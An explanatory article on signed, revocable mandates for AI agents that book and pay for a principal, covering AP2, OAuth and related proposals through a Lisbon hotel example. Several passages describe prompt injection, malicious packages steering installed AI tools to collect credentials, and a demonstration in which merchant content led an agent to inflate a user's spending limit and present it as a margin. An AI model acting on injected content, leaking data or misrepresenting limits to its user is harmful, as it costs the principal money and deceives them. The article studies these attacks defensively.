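# Verifiable and revocable mandates for AI agents that act for a principal

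## What an agent has to prove, and to whom

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that takes a goal in ordinary language and pursues it by operating other software, for example to search, fill in forms, make bookings and pay. The principal is the person or organisation the agent acts for. The verifier is the party that must decide whether to accept the agent's action, such as a merchant, a bank or a public office. On the internet, the verifier usually cannot see the principal and has only what the agent presents. The agent can present a mandate, which is a signed record of what the principal allows it to do, within what limits and until when.

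Suppose Ana authorises a travel agent program to book one hotel room in Lisbon, for at most 400 euros, by Friday. The program finds a hotel that has never dealt with either of them and sends a booking request. If the hotel accepts and Ana later denies authorising the booking, it may end up with an empty room and a reversed charge. Refusing all requests from software would avoid that risk, but the hotel would lose a guest.

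Ana's bank is also a verifier. It must decide whether to release the money, so it needs to check the amount and the payee, while the hotel needs to check the dates and the guest. In their survey of the field, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) stress that permission at one boundary does not establish permission at the next. For example, an agent that may read Ana's passport number is not necessarily allowed to send it to a hotel.

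### Why a password proves so little

The easiest way for Ana to give her agent access to her account is to share her password or let the agent work in a browser where she has already logged in. After a login, a website typically stores a secret string in the browser, which the browser sends back with every request. Anyone who copies that string can impersonate Ana to the website.

In *Proxy-Based Authorization and Accounting for Distributed Systems*, Neuman (1993) identified two defects of this arrangement. Anyone who gets hold of the credentials can use them, and the grant is "all or nothing", so the holder can do whatever the owner could do on any service that accepts them. Ana's login session doesn't contain her limit of 400 euros or show that she asked for a booking. The limit exists only in her instruction to the program, which the hotel never sees. In *Know Your Agent*, Loosemore (2026)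 therefore advises managers of public services and established businesses to treat a valid session as evidence that someone controls the account, and to stop inferring that a human pressed the button.

Pasting card details and a budget into the agent's instructions is hardly better. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) points out that the budget then depends on the model behaving reliably and resisting attack. The best-known attack is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or message that the agent will read.

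Theft of such secrets is common. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) reviews five incidents, including a 2025 attack in which malicious software packages collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines, partly by getting AI tools already installed there to search for them. It also cites a count of 5,205 open-source servers that connect agents to tools, of which 53% relied on fixed keys or tokens and 8.5% used OAuth, the common standard for giving one service limited access to an account at another without sharing the password. These cases concern programmers, but a stolen travel login also works from any machine.

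A mandate helps only if the agent presents one. Loosemore expects that many agents will operate the user's browser, where a service may be unable to tell them from the user. For these agents, he recommends limits on the action, such as a spending cap, a fresh confirmation from the user and a way to undo the result.

### Identity and authority

*Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) distinguishes authentication, which answers "Who said this?", from authorization, which answers "Who is trusted to access this?" The hotel could verify that a well-known travel company runs the booking program and still not know whether Ana sent it.

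Proposals differ on how much a verifier needs to know about identity. An early draft from the IETF, the body that sets many internet standards, proposed certificates that grant a specific authority directly to a cryptographic key, with no person's name attached. On this view, a server needs to check whether the keyholder may perform the action, and establishing identity is "not the problem of interest". South and colleagues instead want every authorisation to be traceable to the digital identity of the human who gave it, so that somebody is accountable. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, add that the agent should have its own identity instead of impersonating its user, and that a service should check both that identity and the delegated authority at every action. The dispute makes little practical difference to a hotel, which needs a guest's name anyway, but a museum selling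 an undated ticket might need only proof of authority.

### Keys, signatures and numbers used once

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and a small change, say from 400 euros to 4,000, gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, it is impractical to find two texts that share a hash, so the hash can stand in for the text.

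A key pair consists of two mathematically linked numbers. The owner keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who asks. To make a digital signature on a mandate, Ana's phone computes the mandate's hash and combines it with her private key. The hotel can check the result with her public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this text. The hotel needs other evidence that this person is Ana, for instance from an identity provider that confirms the key is hers.

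A signed credential is a statement that carries its issuer's signature. A token is a piece of data, often a signed credential, that software presents to a service to obtain access. Many tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them, including a thief. Proof of possession removes that weakness by requiring the holder to prove that it has a particular private key. Ana's mandate names her agent's public key. When the agent presents the mandate, the hotel sends back a nonce, a number used only once, and the agent signs it with the matching private key. A thief who has copied the mandate can't produce that signature. In Neuman's 1993 scheme, the delegate likewise sent the certificate across the network but kept the key that proved possession, so an eavesdropper couldn't use the certificate.

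Ganesan's design, which he has not yet fully built, goes further and keeps the agent's private key in secure hardware, out of reach of the language model. He acknowledges that this does not prevent prompt injection. An attacker who steers the agent that way doesn't need the key, because the agent will sign the attacker's request itself. The limits in the mandate then contain the damage.

Signatures also don't expire by themselves, so a mandate needs an expiry time. For the same reason, an attacker or a faulty program can send a valid message a second time, which is called a replay. A nonce in the mandate serves as a serial number, so the verifier can recognise the repeat.

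### Six questions for the verifier

Lists of what a verifier should check differ in length. Ganesan's list has nine steps, including the strength of the hardware that protects the agent's key. Loosemore's list covers how a person can stop the agent and put things right. To decide whether to accept or refuse a single action, a verifier mostly needs the answers to six questions.

| Question | What the hotel checks | How the booking could fail on this point alone |
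|---|---|---|
| Who granted this authority? | Ana's signature, and grounds for believing the key is hers | A stranger signed in her name |
| Is this the agent named? | The agent's signature on a fresh nonce | Another program presents a copied mandate |
| Does the scope cover the action? | City, number of rooms, price and deadline | The room costs 430 euros |
| Does the mandate belong to this exchange? | The hotel and offer that the mandate names | The agent presents a mandate for another hotel's offer |
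| Is it still in force? | The expiry time and any record of withdrawal | Ana withdrew it on Wednesday |
| Has anyone used it already? | A register of spent mandate numbers | A repeated request books a second room |

The fourth question needs a little more explanation. Ana's mandate, as she signed it, is open: it sets limits for a future exchange and names no hotel. Before the hotel can rely on it, the agent needs a closed mandate, one tied to a particular exchange. Hashes make the tie. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, use

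context hash = SHA-256(task ‖ agent ‖ merchant ‖ scope),

where SHA-256 is a common hash function and ‖ means that the items stand end to end. The signed mandate contains this value. The verifier computes it afresh from the request in front of it and refuses if the two differ. Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Authority*, a white paper from the vendor ChainIT, apply the same idea to the payment itself and hash the payer, payee, amount, currency and other details in a fixed order. A change to the account number after a human has approved the payment then shows up as a different hash.

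A booking can pass the first five questions and still fail the last. Suppose the agent finds a room at 380 euros and sends the mandate. The hotel books the room, but its confirmation gets lost, so the agent concludes that the request failed and tries again. Ana signed the mandate, and her agent holds the right key. The price is below the 400 euro limit, the mandate names this hotel and this offer, Tuesday is before the expiry date, and Ana has withdrawn nothing. If the hotel checks nothing else, it books a second room and bills her 760 euros in total, although nobody forged, stole or altered anything.

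To prevent a mandate from being used twice, the verifier records its number at first use and refuses it afterwards. In Neuman's 1993 electronic cheque scheme, the accounting server had to remember each number only until the cheque expired, because after that it could refuse the cheque based on the date alone. The verifier must look up and record the number in one indivisible step, or it could accept two simultaneous requests that use the same number.

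Lan and colleagues, who work at eBay, simulated such failures for the Agent Payments Protocol, a standard for signed purchase mandates, as it stood in early 2026. A verifier that checked only signature and expiry stopped none of the replayed or redirected mandates. One that also checked the context hash and a register of nonces stopped all of them, taking about 3.8 milliseconds per check under a load of 10,000 transactions a second. This contrast was nearly guaranteed, since the first verifier had no check that could have caught a replay. The more informative result is that neither addition could replace the other, because the hash catches a mandate presented to the wrong merchant and the register catches one presented twice. According to *ActWithin* (2026), version 0.2 of the protocol, as documented in November 2026, provides for cumulative budgets and a maximum number of uses.

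However, a hotel's register doesn't show whether a mandate has been used at another hotel. If two copies of the agent present the same open mandate to two hotels, its number is new to each of them. Only a party that both hotels consult, perhaps the payment provider, can notice that the copies are booking two rooms when Ana asked for one.

### Four ways for authority to end

People say "cancelled" for several different acts, and a verifier that confuses them will refuse good mandates or accept bad ones.

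A mandate expires on its set date without anyone having to act, even if every network is down. But if Ana changes her mind on Wednesday and the mandate runs until Friday, others have two more days to use authority she no longer wants to give. Shorter lifetimes reduce this exposure window but require more frequent renewals. Lampson and colleagues gave delegations a life of about 30 minutes, after which the delegate had to ask for a renewal and somebody had to be available to grant it.

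Revoking the mandate permanently withdraws this one grant before it expires. Ana's other mandates remain valid. The difficulty is informing the hotel, because a signed mandate looks exactly the same after revocation as before.

If a thief has taken Ana's private key, she should revoke the key itself, because the thief could sign a new mandate after she cancels the hotel one. This is a much larger step than cancelling one mandate, since it puts in doubt the validity of every mandate signed with that key, including the one for the train ticket she did order. If the agent's key leaks instead, Ana can revoke the mandates that name it and keep her own key.

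Suspension is reversible. If the bank sees two bookings on one mandate, it can suspend the mandate, ask Ana which booking she meant, and release or revoke the mandate once she replies. Blackburn and colleagues build their system around a similar separation between a lasting record of someone's authority and a fresh decision about whether they may use it now. That decision can be "hold" or "review", and a hold leaves the record unchanged. A system that can't suspend a mandate has to revoke it on suspicion, so Ana must sign a new one after every false alarm.

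Ending an agent's authority does not by itself stop work that has already begun. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a message that is waiting in a queue when the approval for it ends.

### From workstations to language models

The problem is older than AI agents. Around 1990, the delegate was a workstation or server that had to fetch files for a logged-in user. In *An architecture for practical delegation in a distributed system*, Gasser and McDermott (1990) offered cryptographic assurance that the user had authorised the delegation, and a way to end it on demand, for example at logout, without requiring a trusted server to stay online. In *An analysis of the proxy problem in distributed systems*, Varadharajan, Allen and Black compared two signature-based schemes and proposed several ways to revoke a delegation.

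Lampson and colleagues designed a way for logging out to end a workstation's authority to act for the user. The user's long-lasting delegation to the workstation counted only with a countersignature from a temporary key, which the workstation created at login and erased at logout. Without that key, the workstation could not renew its authority, which expired within half an hour even if an attacker later took over the machine. *SPKI Certificate Theory* (Ellison, 1999) treated date ranges, revocation lists, periodic revalidation and one-time online checks as distinct conditions on a certificate's validity.

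The delegates in these systems were conventional programs. A language-model agent chooses its steps as it goes, while reading text from strangers. South and colleagues applied the older work to such agents in January 2025. They use "authenticated delegation" to mean that third parties can verify that they are dealing with an AI agent, that it acts for a specific human user, and that it has the permissions it needs. Their design extends OAuth and OpenID Connect, the standard behind many "sign in with" buttons. Ana would log in to an identity provider, register her agent there and sign a delegation token. This token refers to two others, one describing her and one describing the agent. It also includes the scope and either an expiry time or an address where a service can check for revocation.

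South and colleagues proposed a design but reported no experiment. They acknowledged that the identity provider could see which services Ana's agent visits, and that Ana might have to sign in to each one separately. They published the argument again that summer as a position paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning.

### What a valid signature cannot show

Even if all six answers are good, Ana can still get the wrong room. She asked for somewhere quiet, and the agent booked a room above a nightclub for 395 euros. Instructions in ordinary language leave a lot open. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) gives the example "Handle my travel", which sets no spending limit and does not specify whether the agent may buy a non-refundable ticket. Someone has to turn the instruction into fields that a machine can check. South and colleagues suggest that a language model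 should draft the rules and the user should review them, but they concede that users may overlook subtle errors. Ana's signature then covers any errors she missed in the draft.

*AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards, calls it a "category error" to assume that correct cryptography implies correct meaning. In its example, an agent steals data from a database while holding a flawless proof that it had permission to open the database. *HDP* (2026), which describes a protocol for recording what a human has delegated, states that the record does not enforce anything.

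Bhatia and Neuman, who also wrote the 1993 paper, explain in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) why more checking will not close the gap. A system can predict whether a booking will stay under 400 euros and confirm afterwards whether it did. It cannot confirm whether the booking was what Ana wanted, because the only standard is in her head, and her later feedback partly measures how much she will put up with. Bhatia and Neuman therefore object to the name of Verifiable Intent, a standard that Mastercard and Google released in early 2026, though they accept that its cryptography is sound.

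Bhatia and Neuman's remedy is to report whether the action passes the rules and, separately, an estimate of how well it fits the user's intent, with the uncertainty stated. The estimate may help Ana decide when her agent should stop and ask. It is of little use to the hotel, which can't see the conversation it is based on, and Bhatia and Neuman argue that a bare score does more harm than no score if the recipient simply trusts it. The signatures on the mandate don't prove the agent's loyalty either, since they will verify even if the agent chose this hotel because it pays the agent's maker a commission.

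## A signed mandate for one purchase: the Agent Payments Protocol

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, defines a file format for mandates like Ana's and sets rules for who signs and checks them. Google announced it in September 2025 and released version 0.2 in April 2026. *Beyond the Mandate*, a security analysis of version 0.2 (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026), explains that the first release mainly covered purchases the user approves on the spot. Version 0.2 added purchases that an agent completes after the user has left, and only these need an open mandate.

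AP2 splits Ana's permission into a checkout mandate, which shows the hotel what she agreed to buy, and a payment mandate, which shows the companies that move the money what she agreed to pay. Three parties take part besides the agent and the hotel. The trusted surface is the screen on which Ana reads and approves a mandate. The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, manages her payment details and releases them for a particular purchase. The hotel's payment processor collects the money. One company may fill several of these roles.

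### From request to receipt

If Ana is away from her phone when the agent finds a room, a purchase under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the core specification, runs like this:

1. Ana tells the agent what she wants, and the agent drafts an open checkout mandate and an open payment mandate.
2. The trusted surface shows her the drafts and asks her to confirm, for instance with a fingerprint. It must run on ordinary code without a language model.
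3. The trusted surface has both open mandates signed and hands them to the agent. Each contains the agent's public key. Ana can now leave.
4. The agent picks a room, and the hotel sends back a signed offer with the details and the price.
5. The agent computes the hash of that offer, writes it into a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate, and signs both with its own private key.
6. The agent sends the open and closed payment mandates to the credential provider, which checks them and releases a payment token for this purchase.
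7. The agent sends the token and the two checkout mandates to the hotel. The hotel checks the mandates and asks its processor to take the money, and the processor checks that the token belongs to this offer.
8. The hotel and the processor each return a signed receipt. It contains the hash of the closed mandate and records either success or an error.

If Ana is still there when the offer arrives, she can approve the closed mandates herself and needs no open ones.

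AP2 uses these signatures because its *Security and Privacy Considerations* assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, and treat every language model in the process as a potential attacker. The agent carries the hotel's offer to Ana's wallet and Ana's mandate to the hotel. Each side signs what it sends, so the agent can't change the offer or the mandate without invalidating the signature on it.

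### Ana's booking, field by field

| Field | Value for Ana's booking | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| `checkout.line_items` (open) | One room from a list of acceptable rooms | Hotel |
| `payment.amount_range` (open) | At most 40000 cents, in euros | Credential provider |
| `payment.allowed_payees` (open) | The hotels that offer those rooms | Credential provider |
| `payment.reference` (open) | Hash of the open checkout mandate | Payment processor |
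| `cnf` (open) | The travel agent program's public key | Hotel and credential provider |
| `exp` (open) | Friday, midnight | Hotel and credential provider |
| `checkout_hash` (closed) | Hash of the hotel's signed offer | Hotel |
| `transaction_id` (closed) | The same hash | Payment processor |
| `payment_amount` (closed) | 38000 cents, in euros | Credential provider |

The hotel starts with the signature on the open mandate, which it must have some reason to trust. That mandate's `cnf` ("confirmation") field contains the agent's public key, which the hotel uses to check the signature on the closed mandate. The closed mandate also contains a hash of the open one, so a thief can't attach the closed mandate to a more generous open one. The hotel then checks the room against the list and recomputes `checkout_hash` from the offer it made. If the agent agreed to 380 euros and the hotel has since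 changed the offer to 395, the hashes differ and the hotel must refuse.

This format can express Ana's 400-euro limit, but AP2's documentation is inconsistent about units. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* defines the limit in `amount_range` as a whole number of cents, yet the example beside that definition uses 100.50, and the example for a separate budget field uses 1000.00. If an agent writes 400 and the verifier interprets it as cents, Ana's limit is four euros, too low to be useful. An agent that writes 40000 for a verifier that expects euros raises her limit to 40,000 euros, and every signature still verifies.

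Travel, such as "a hotel room in Lisbon", suits this format less well than shoes or concert tickets do. The `line_items` constraint lists acceptable products by identifier, often a stock number, and version 0.2 defines no constraint for a city or for the dates of a stay. Ana's agent could search before she signs and list, say, six suitable rooms, but it then couldn't book a seventh hotel that made a better offer on Thursday. AP2 also allows new constraint types, so somebody could define one for cities, but every hotel's software would have to support it. A merchant can also bring the user back to confirm when a request doesn't specify a particular product.

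### Who vouches for Ana's consent

AP2's *Agent Authorization* offers two ways to make the signature on the open mandate trustworthy.

In the user credential model, an issuer, perhaps Ana's bank, gives her a signed credential in advance. A wallet on her phone holds the credential, shows her the draft mandate and signs the mandate with the credential's key. The hotel has to trust the issuer but needs no relationship with the maker of the travel program, and Ana can use the same credential to authorise many agents.

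In the trusted agent provider model, Ana needs no credential. The company behind the travel program shows her the draft on its own screen and signs it with a company key. This is simpler to set up, but the hotel must decide separately whether to trust each company whose agents contact it. Under the Universal Commerce Protocol, a companion standard for catalogues and checkouts, the hotel gets the key from the company's published profile in this model and from Ana's digital payment credential in the user credential model (UCP, 2026).

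The models differ most when Ana denies having approved anything. With a user credential, the hotel can produce a signature made with a key in her wallet. With a trusted agent provider, it can produce only the company's signed statement that she pressed the button, and the company may earn a commission on the booking. AP2 requires the company to keep the signing key away from the agent and to use it only through the trusted surface, but the hotel cannot check that it does. The user credential is therefore better evidence, although contract and agency law determine who bears the loss. The advantage shrinks if the agent's maker also issues the credential, which AP2 permits.

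### Why an unknown limit must count as a failure

AP2 requires a verifier to treat any constraint it doesn't recognise as one the purchase has failed to meet. Web software, by contrast, often skips unfamiliar fields so that old programs keep working when someone adds a new field.

Every constraint limits the agent's authority, so software that ignores one gives the agent more authority than the principal granted. Suppose Ana's mandate includes a new constraint, "refundable bookings only", that the hotel's two-year-old software doesn't recognize. If the software ignored the constraint, the hotel would accept a non-refundable booking under a mandate that forbids it. The agent could then bypass Ana's restriction by choosing a hotel with outdated software, and an attacker could look for such hotels.

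Refusing also has a drawback. A new constraint is useless until verifiers support it, and until then careful users who add it are refused more often than users who don't. To reduce this problem, AP2 has the verifier return a specific error, `unresolved_constraint`. The parties may respond by asking Ana to approve the finished offer herself, so she keeps her condition but has to be present for the purchase.

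The rule protects only the constraints in the mandate. If the agent leaves out `allowed_payees`, the mandate has no limit on who may receive the money, and AP2 doesn't flag the omission as suspicious.

### Two hotels and one limit of 400 euros

In AP2, the credential provider is the party that could notice two copies of an agent using one open mandate at two hotels, but the protocol doesn't always require it to act.

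Suppose both copies hold the agent's private key and each has found a room at 380 euros. Each signs a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate for its own hotel. Each hotel finds that its own offer matches the hash, that the room is on Ana's list and that the quantity is one. The credential provider receives two payment mandates and compares each with `amount_range`, which limits a single payment. Both are under 400 euros, so both pass. If the provider does only what the specification requires, Ana pays 760 euros for two rooms.

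AP2 forbids this through a rule that the agent must follow. After presenting an open mandate, the agent must not present it again until it receives a signed receipt rejecting the first attempt. If the receipt shows success, the agent reduces what it may still do with the open mandate, often to nothing. The agent makes this change in its own records. The signed mandate stays the same, so a hotel that sees it later can't tell that it has already been used. Credential providers, card networks and processors can reject overlapping mandates but don't have to.

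This looks odd in a protocol that treats the agent as a potential attacker. A reasonable defence is that "the agent" includes ordinary code as well as a language model. AP2's *Implementation Considerations* suggest that deterministic code should examine each closed mandate before it is signed, and the security rules require receipts to be kept out of the model's reach. A hijacked model can then request a second signature repeatedly without getting one. The defence holds as long as all copies of the agent share one set of records, the signing key stays secure and the company running the agent is honest, but the hotel cannot verify any of these conditions.

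Even when everyone obeys the rule, it can block Ana's booking until Friday. If Hotel A never answers, for example because its server in Lisbon has crashed, the agent has no rejection receipt and is not allowed to try Hotel B.

Some AP2 constraints do require a running total. `payment.budget` caps the sum of all payments under a mandate, and `payment.agent_recurrence` can cap their number. AP2 defines both for repeated purchases such as subscriptions, but Ana's agent could describe her single booking as a recurring purchase with at most one occurrence and a total budget of 400 euros. The credential provider would then have to refuse a second payment of 380 euros. This only works if the provider's software keeps track of earlier payments. Farigate, a vendor whose product checks AP2 mandates, records both constraints as evidence but does not enforce them yet, though it plans to, according to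 its documentation. This approach also fails if Ana's mandate allows two cards from different credential providers, because each would keep its own total.

Aviv and colleagues set a stricter standard than AP2's wording does. Under their standard, verifiers accept reuse of an open mandate only if its recurrence and budget constraints allow it. They rate the misuse of one mandate for several purchases as a medium risk, with a score of 6.3 out of 10 for a single agent and 6.7 for several agents working in parallel. These scores are probably too low. The scoring method averages a conventional severity score with a score for how much the attack depends on AI-specific features such as autonomy or unpredictability. This misuse has a conventional score of 8.9, higher than the 8.3 of the manipulation attack that they rate as a high risk. It drops to medium because it depends so little on AI-specific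 features, but that doesn't reduce the harm to a buyer who ends up with two hotel rooms.

### Two ways to keep count

Lan and colleagues simulated a register of used numbers and a context hash. A verifier with both checks would still accept both closed mandates for Ana's two hotels, because the mandates have different numbers and each names the hotel that receives it. The simulation did not include two closed mandates derived from one open mandate. It also predates version 0.2 of the protocol, which added its own defences against replay.

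Registering the open mandate as well as the closed one would fix this. The obvious worry is memory. In Lan and colleagues' simulation, the register peaked at about 12 megabytes with 10,000 requests a second, even when it kept each number for up to five minutes. They conclude that storage depends on peak traffic and not on accumulated history. But each run lasted only ten seconds, so the register never had to hold more than 100,000 numbers. At the same request rate and size per entry, a register that keeps numbers for their proposed 60 seconds would grow to roughly 72 megabytes, and one that keeps open mandates for an hour would need a little over 4 gigabytes. An ordinary server can hold that, so storage is a weak reason to leave the check optional, at least for short-lived mandates. Getting both hotels' payments to pass through the same register is harder.

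To enforce the shared limit, the Provable Authority protocol of Blackburn and colleagues reserves the amount of each payment from the remaining budget, in one indivisible step, before permitting the payment. Reserving 380 euros for Hotel A leaves 20 euros, so Hotel B's request fails even if it arrives a millisecond later. The system issues a payment credential only after the reservation. The credential covers one exact transaction, and the payment system uses it up as it pays. A separate credential lets the agent search and propose purchases, but payment systems must reject it as authority to pay.

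This is the right order for Ana's case, but it requires one party to keep the balance for everybody and raises the question of when to release the money if a hotel stops responding after the reservation. The white paper illustrates the protocol with a worked scenario and reports no experiment, so it has no figures for speed or failure rate to compare with those of Lan and colleagues.

### What the security tests found

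Using a mandate twice requires no deception, but most published attacks on AP2 influence what goes into a mandate before anyone signs it. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) tested prompt injection against a shopping agent built on version 0.1 of the protocol. According to a summary by Aviv and colleagues, malicious content could change how the agent ranked products and make it leak user data, even though the mandates carried valid signatures.

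Aviv and colleagues catalogued 48 threats to AP2 version 0.2 across five setups, from a single agent on each side to a marketplace or tool server that buyer and seller share. They rated eight threats as high risk in at least one setup. They found no complete public deployment of AP2 to test, so they built their own and developed five demonstrations that cover all eight. They assumed that nobody can forge a signature or skip a check that AP2 prescribes.

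In one demonstration, a user asks for a camera for at most 50 dollars but approves a mandate for up to 80 dollars with no restriction on the payee. The merchant then sells the same camera for 80 dollars. Information from the merchant had suggested that the purchase needed some room above the user's limit, and an update had loosened the instructions for the part of the agent that should have warned the user. The screen showed the 80-dollar limit but presented it as a margin, and the user, seeing no warning, agreed.

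Aviv and colleagues propose a remedy that is mostly conventional programming. A fixed rule outside the language model should decide when to alert the user, and merchant content may be used as a source for the price but never as a reason to raise the limit. The trusted surface should display the exact maximum, flag a missing payee restriction and reject any ceiling above the user's own limit. For this last check, the surface must get the limit directly from the user, because a manipulated agent could misreport it as well as inflate the ceiling.

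Other high-rated threats concern the systems around the mandate. One is a mismatch that silently switches AP2 off, so the purchase goes ahead without its checks. UCP partly addresses this by requiring the merchant to refuse any checkout without an AP2 mandate once the merchant and the buyer's platform have both declared support for them. The rule doesn't help if a declaration is lost before the two sides compare what they support. Another threat is that a credential provider serving many merchants from one system fails to keep their data separate, exposing one merchant's customers to another.

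Aviv and colleagues give a lower rating to a problem that matters a good deal for travel. If Ana books through a marketplace, her mandate may name only the marketplace and not the hotel, which sets the price and the cancellation terms. If the room turned out not to exist, the signed record would then identify only the marketplace.

The demonstrations show that such failures are possible in a plausible system, but not how often they would occur with a real agent. The researchers used their own testbed, so a real deployment could do better or worse depending on how carefully it is run.

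### Ending a mandate early

AP2's documentation contains no procedure for revoking a mandate. The protocol relies on expiry instead, and the documentation recommends giving an open mandate the shortest lifetime in which the agent can finish the task. In the examples, open mandates last one hour.

An hour of exposure is tolerable when an agent is buying a pair of shoes, but Ana's agent has until Friday to book a room. She could sign a new one-hour mandate every hour, but she would have to approve each one on the trusted surface, which would leave her little reason to delegate the booking. The workstations of the early 1990s renewed their half-hour delegations automatically, but AP2's open mandates have no automatic renewal because each one records a human decision.

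AP2 does recommend that the shopping agent give users a way to manage their active mandates. Ana could open the travel program and delete the mandate there. That works if the program is sound, but if she is cancelling because it has started to behave strangely, she has to rely on that same program to delete its own mandate. The hotel and the bank would not know about the deletion. According to AP2, managing mandates from an outside wallet "could make sense" but is out of scope.

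The lack of a prescribed way to cancel a mandate also makes it a bigger problem when a hotel doesn't answer. If Ana hears nothing from Hotel A and signs a second mandate so that the agent can try elsewhere, the first remains valid, leaving her with two mandates for 400 euros each.

Expiry is even less adequate for the user credential behind the mandates, which is valid for more than six years in AP2's example. If someone steals its key, the user can't wait for the credential to expire. AP2 allows a mandate to include any field that the underlying credential format defines, including one that points to a published status list. But AP2's verification steps don't mention that field, so an issuer that uses it can't count on a hotel reading it.

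Provable Authority includes a check for withdrawn authority in every payment. The system releases money only if ten conditions hold, including that the authority is still valid and that the information about its status is fresh. A recent signed snapshot of the status may be enough for low-risk payments, but the system checks the live status for riskier ones. Ana's cancellation on Wednesday would stop a payment on Thursday, provided the relevant service is reachable.

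Verifiable Intent, Mastercard's counterpart to AP2, also builds a chain of signed credentials, intended to show that an agent stayed within the scope a person gave it. Mastercard designed the format to work with different agent protocols, wallets and other payment networks. Legal Context Protocol, a third-party guide, describes three layers. In the bottom layer, an issuer ties the consumer's identity to a payment instrument for about a year. In the layer above, the user signs an authorisation with constraints such as limits on the amount. If someone steals the key to a year-long credential in its second month, expiry alone isn't enough protection, so a bank considering the draft should check early on how an issuer withdraws a credential and how a merchant finds out.

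### Where the standards stand

In April 2026 Google and Mastercard handed their specifications to the FIDO Alliance, the industry association behind passkeys. According to The Paypers' *Google donates Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance*, Google wants to keep AP2 independent of any one platform and speed up its adoption. Work on the core specification continues in two FIDO working groups, one for agent authentication and one for payments. *Verifiable Intent* is a version 0.1 draft maintained by Mastercard, according to its README. EMVCo, through which the large card networks set common technical standards, has its own draft framework for agent payments.

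AP2 version 0.2 defines which signed records count as evidence in a dispute but leaves the handling of disputes to others. It also doesn't cover delegation from one shopping agent to another, so Ana's travel program can't use AP2 alone to pass part of the job to a second agent. Google's published sample agents work with simulated payment providers, and Aviv and colleagues found no complete public deployment in August 2026. The gap in the rules that allows the double booking described above therefore isn't known to have affected anyone.

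OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, which appeared in November 2026, avoids the gap by asking the user to approve each purchase. In AP2's terms, this resembles having the user approve every closed mandate directly. There is no open mandate, so two hotels can't use the same one, and Ana has nothing to revoke if she changes her mind before approving. But if the last good room in Lisbon appears at three in the morning, the agent has to wake her or miss the room.

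## Access granted by the company itself: the Personal Agent Protocol and the Drift token theft

AP2 begins with a permission that Ana signs. In the other common design, the company that holds her account issues the permission as a token after she agrees to it on the company's website. Suppose Ana belongs to the loyalty programme of a hotel chain with a branch in Lisbon. The chain keeps her reservations, points and a stored card, and her travel agent program needs access to that account to book at the members' rate. The chain creates a token for the program, and when the program later presents it, the chain only has to recognise its own token.

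### How OAuth grants limited access

Most tokens of this kind follow OAuth. That standard is nearly two decades old, and the IETF group that maintains it is now reconsidering parts of it. Flanagan (2026), in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, describes a series of meetings in September 2026 at which the group examined whether old assumptions still hold when software agents act with less human involvement. The basic exchange remains the same:

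1. The agent sends Ana's browser to the chain's website, along with the agent's own identifier and a list of the scopes it wants, such as `bookings:read` and `bookings:write`.
2. Ana logs in there. A consent page names the agent and lists the scopes, and she approves them.
3. The chain sends her browser back to the agent with a code that works once.
4. The agent contacts the chain directly and swaps the code for an access token and, usually, a refresh token.
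5. The agent attaches the access token to every request. When that token expires, the agent uses the refresh token to get another, without involving Ana.

Exchanging a code for the tokens keeps them out of the browser, where other programs might read them. Someone could still intercept the code, so the agent sends the hash of a random number in step 1 and reveals the number in step 4. A thief who has only the code can't supply the number.

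The access token travels with every request and may pass through many servers, so companies make it expire quickly, after an hour in the OAuth standard's examples. The refresh token goes only to the server that issued it and can last for months, which makes it more valuable to a thief.

A scope is a label whose meaning the company decides. `bookings:write` normally covers any booking, so Ana's agent could use it for a 4,000-euro suite as easily as for a 380-euro room. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, an extension the IETF published in 2023, lets a program ask for a more exact permission, such as one payment of a stated amount to a stated payee. If the company's software doesn't support that type of request, the 400-euro limit exists only in Ana's instruction to the agent, just as it did when she shared her password.

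### Recording who acts for whom

If the chain's records show only that "Ana" made a booking, nobody can tell later whether she or her program did it. Under the IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (2020), the program sends the chain's authorisation server one token that represents Ana and another that represents the program itself. If the server's policy permits the combination, it issues a new token that identifies Ana in the `sub` (subject) field and the program in the `act` (actor) field.

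The standard calls this delegation and distinguishes it from impersonation, in which the new token contains only Ana's identity and doesn't show the receiving service that a program is involved. The standard allows both, so a company that wants a record of the agent has to choose delegation.

Ana's program hands part of its work to a second agent, say a room finder. After another exchange, the token contains a record inside a record:

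`{"sub": "ana", "act": {"sub": "room-finder", "act": {"sub": "travel-agent"}}}`

The outermost actor is the one now making the request. Under the standard, services must base access decisions on Ana and the current actor, and may treat earlier actors only as information. The token therefore records how the authority was passed along, but the nesting does not ensure that the room finder received less authority than the travel program had.

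### Taking the token back

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation*, an IETF standard from 2013, defines a short request for ending a grant. The program identifies itself and sends the token to an address the company reserves for these requests. The server checks that it issued the token to this program and then cancels it. If the program revokes its refresh token, the server should also cancel the access tokens that came from the same grant, if it can. The server reports success even if it has never seen the token, because the token already doesn't work.

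The program sends this request, so if Ana is cancelling because the program has begun to misbehave, she needs a page in her account at the chain that lists connected programs and lets her disconnect them. Large services commonly have such a page, though the revocation standard doesn't require it. With it, Ana can cancel without going through the agent, which AP2 gives her no standard way to do.

Revocation is simple here because the hotel chain both issues and verifies the token. It marks the token as cancelled in its own database, and the next request fails. It doesn't need to publish a list of cancelled tokens for others to check, as the issuer of a mandate that any hotel may accept would.

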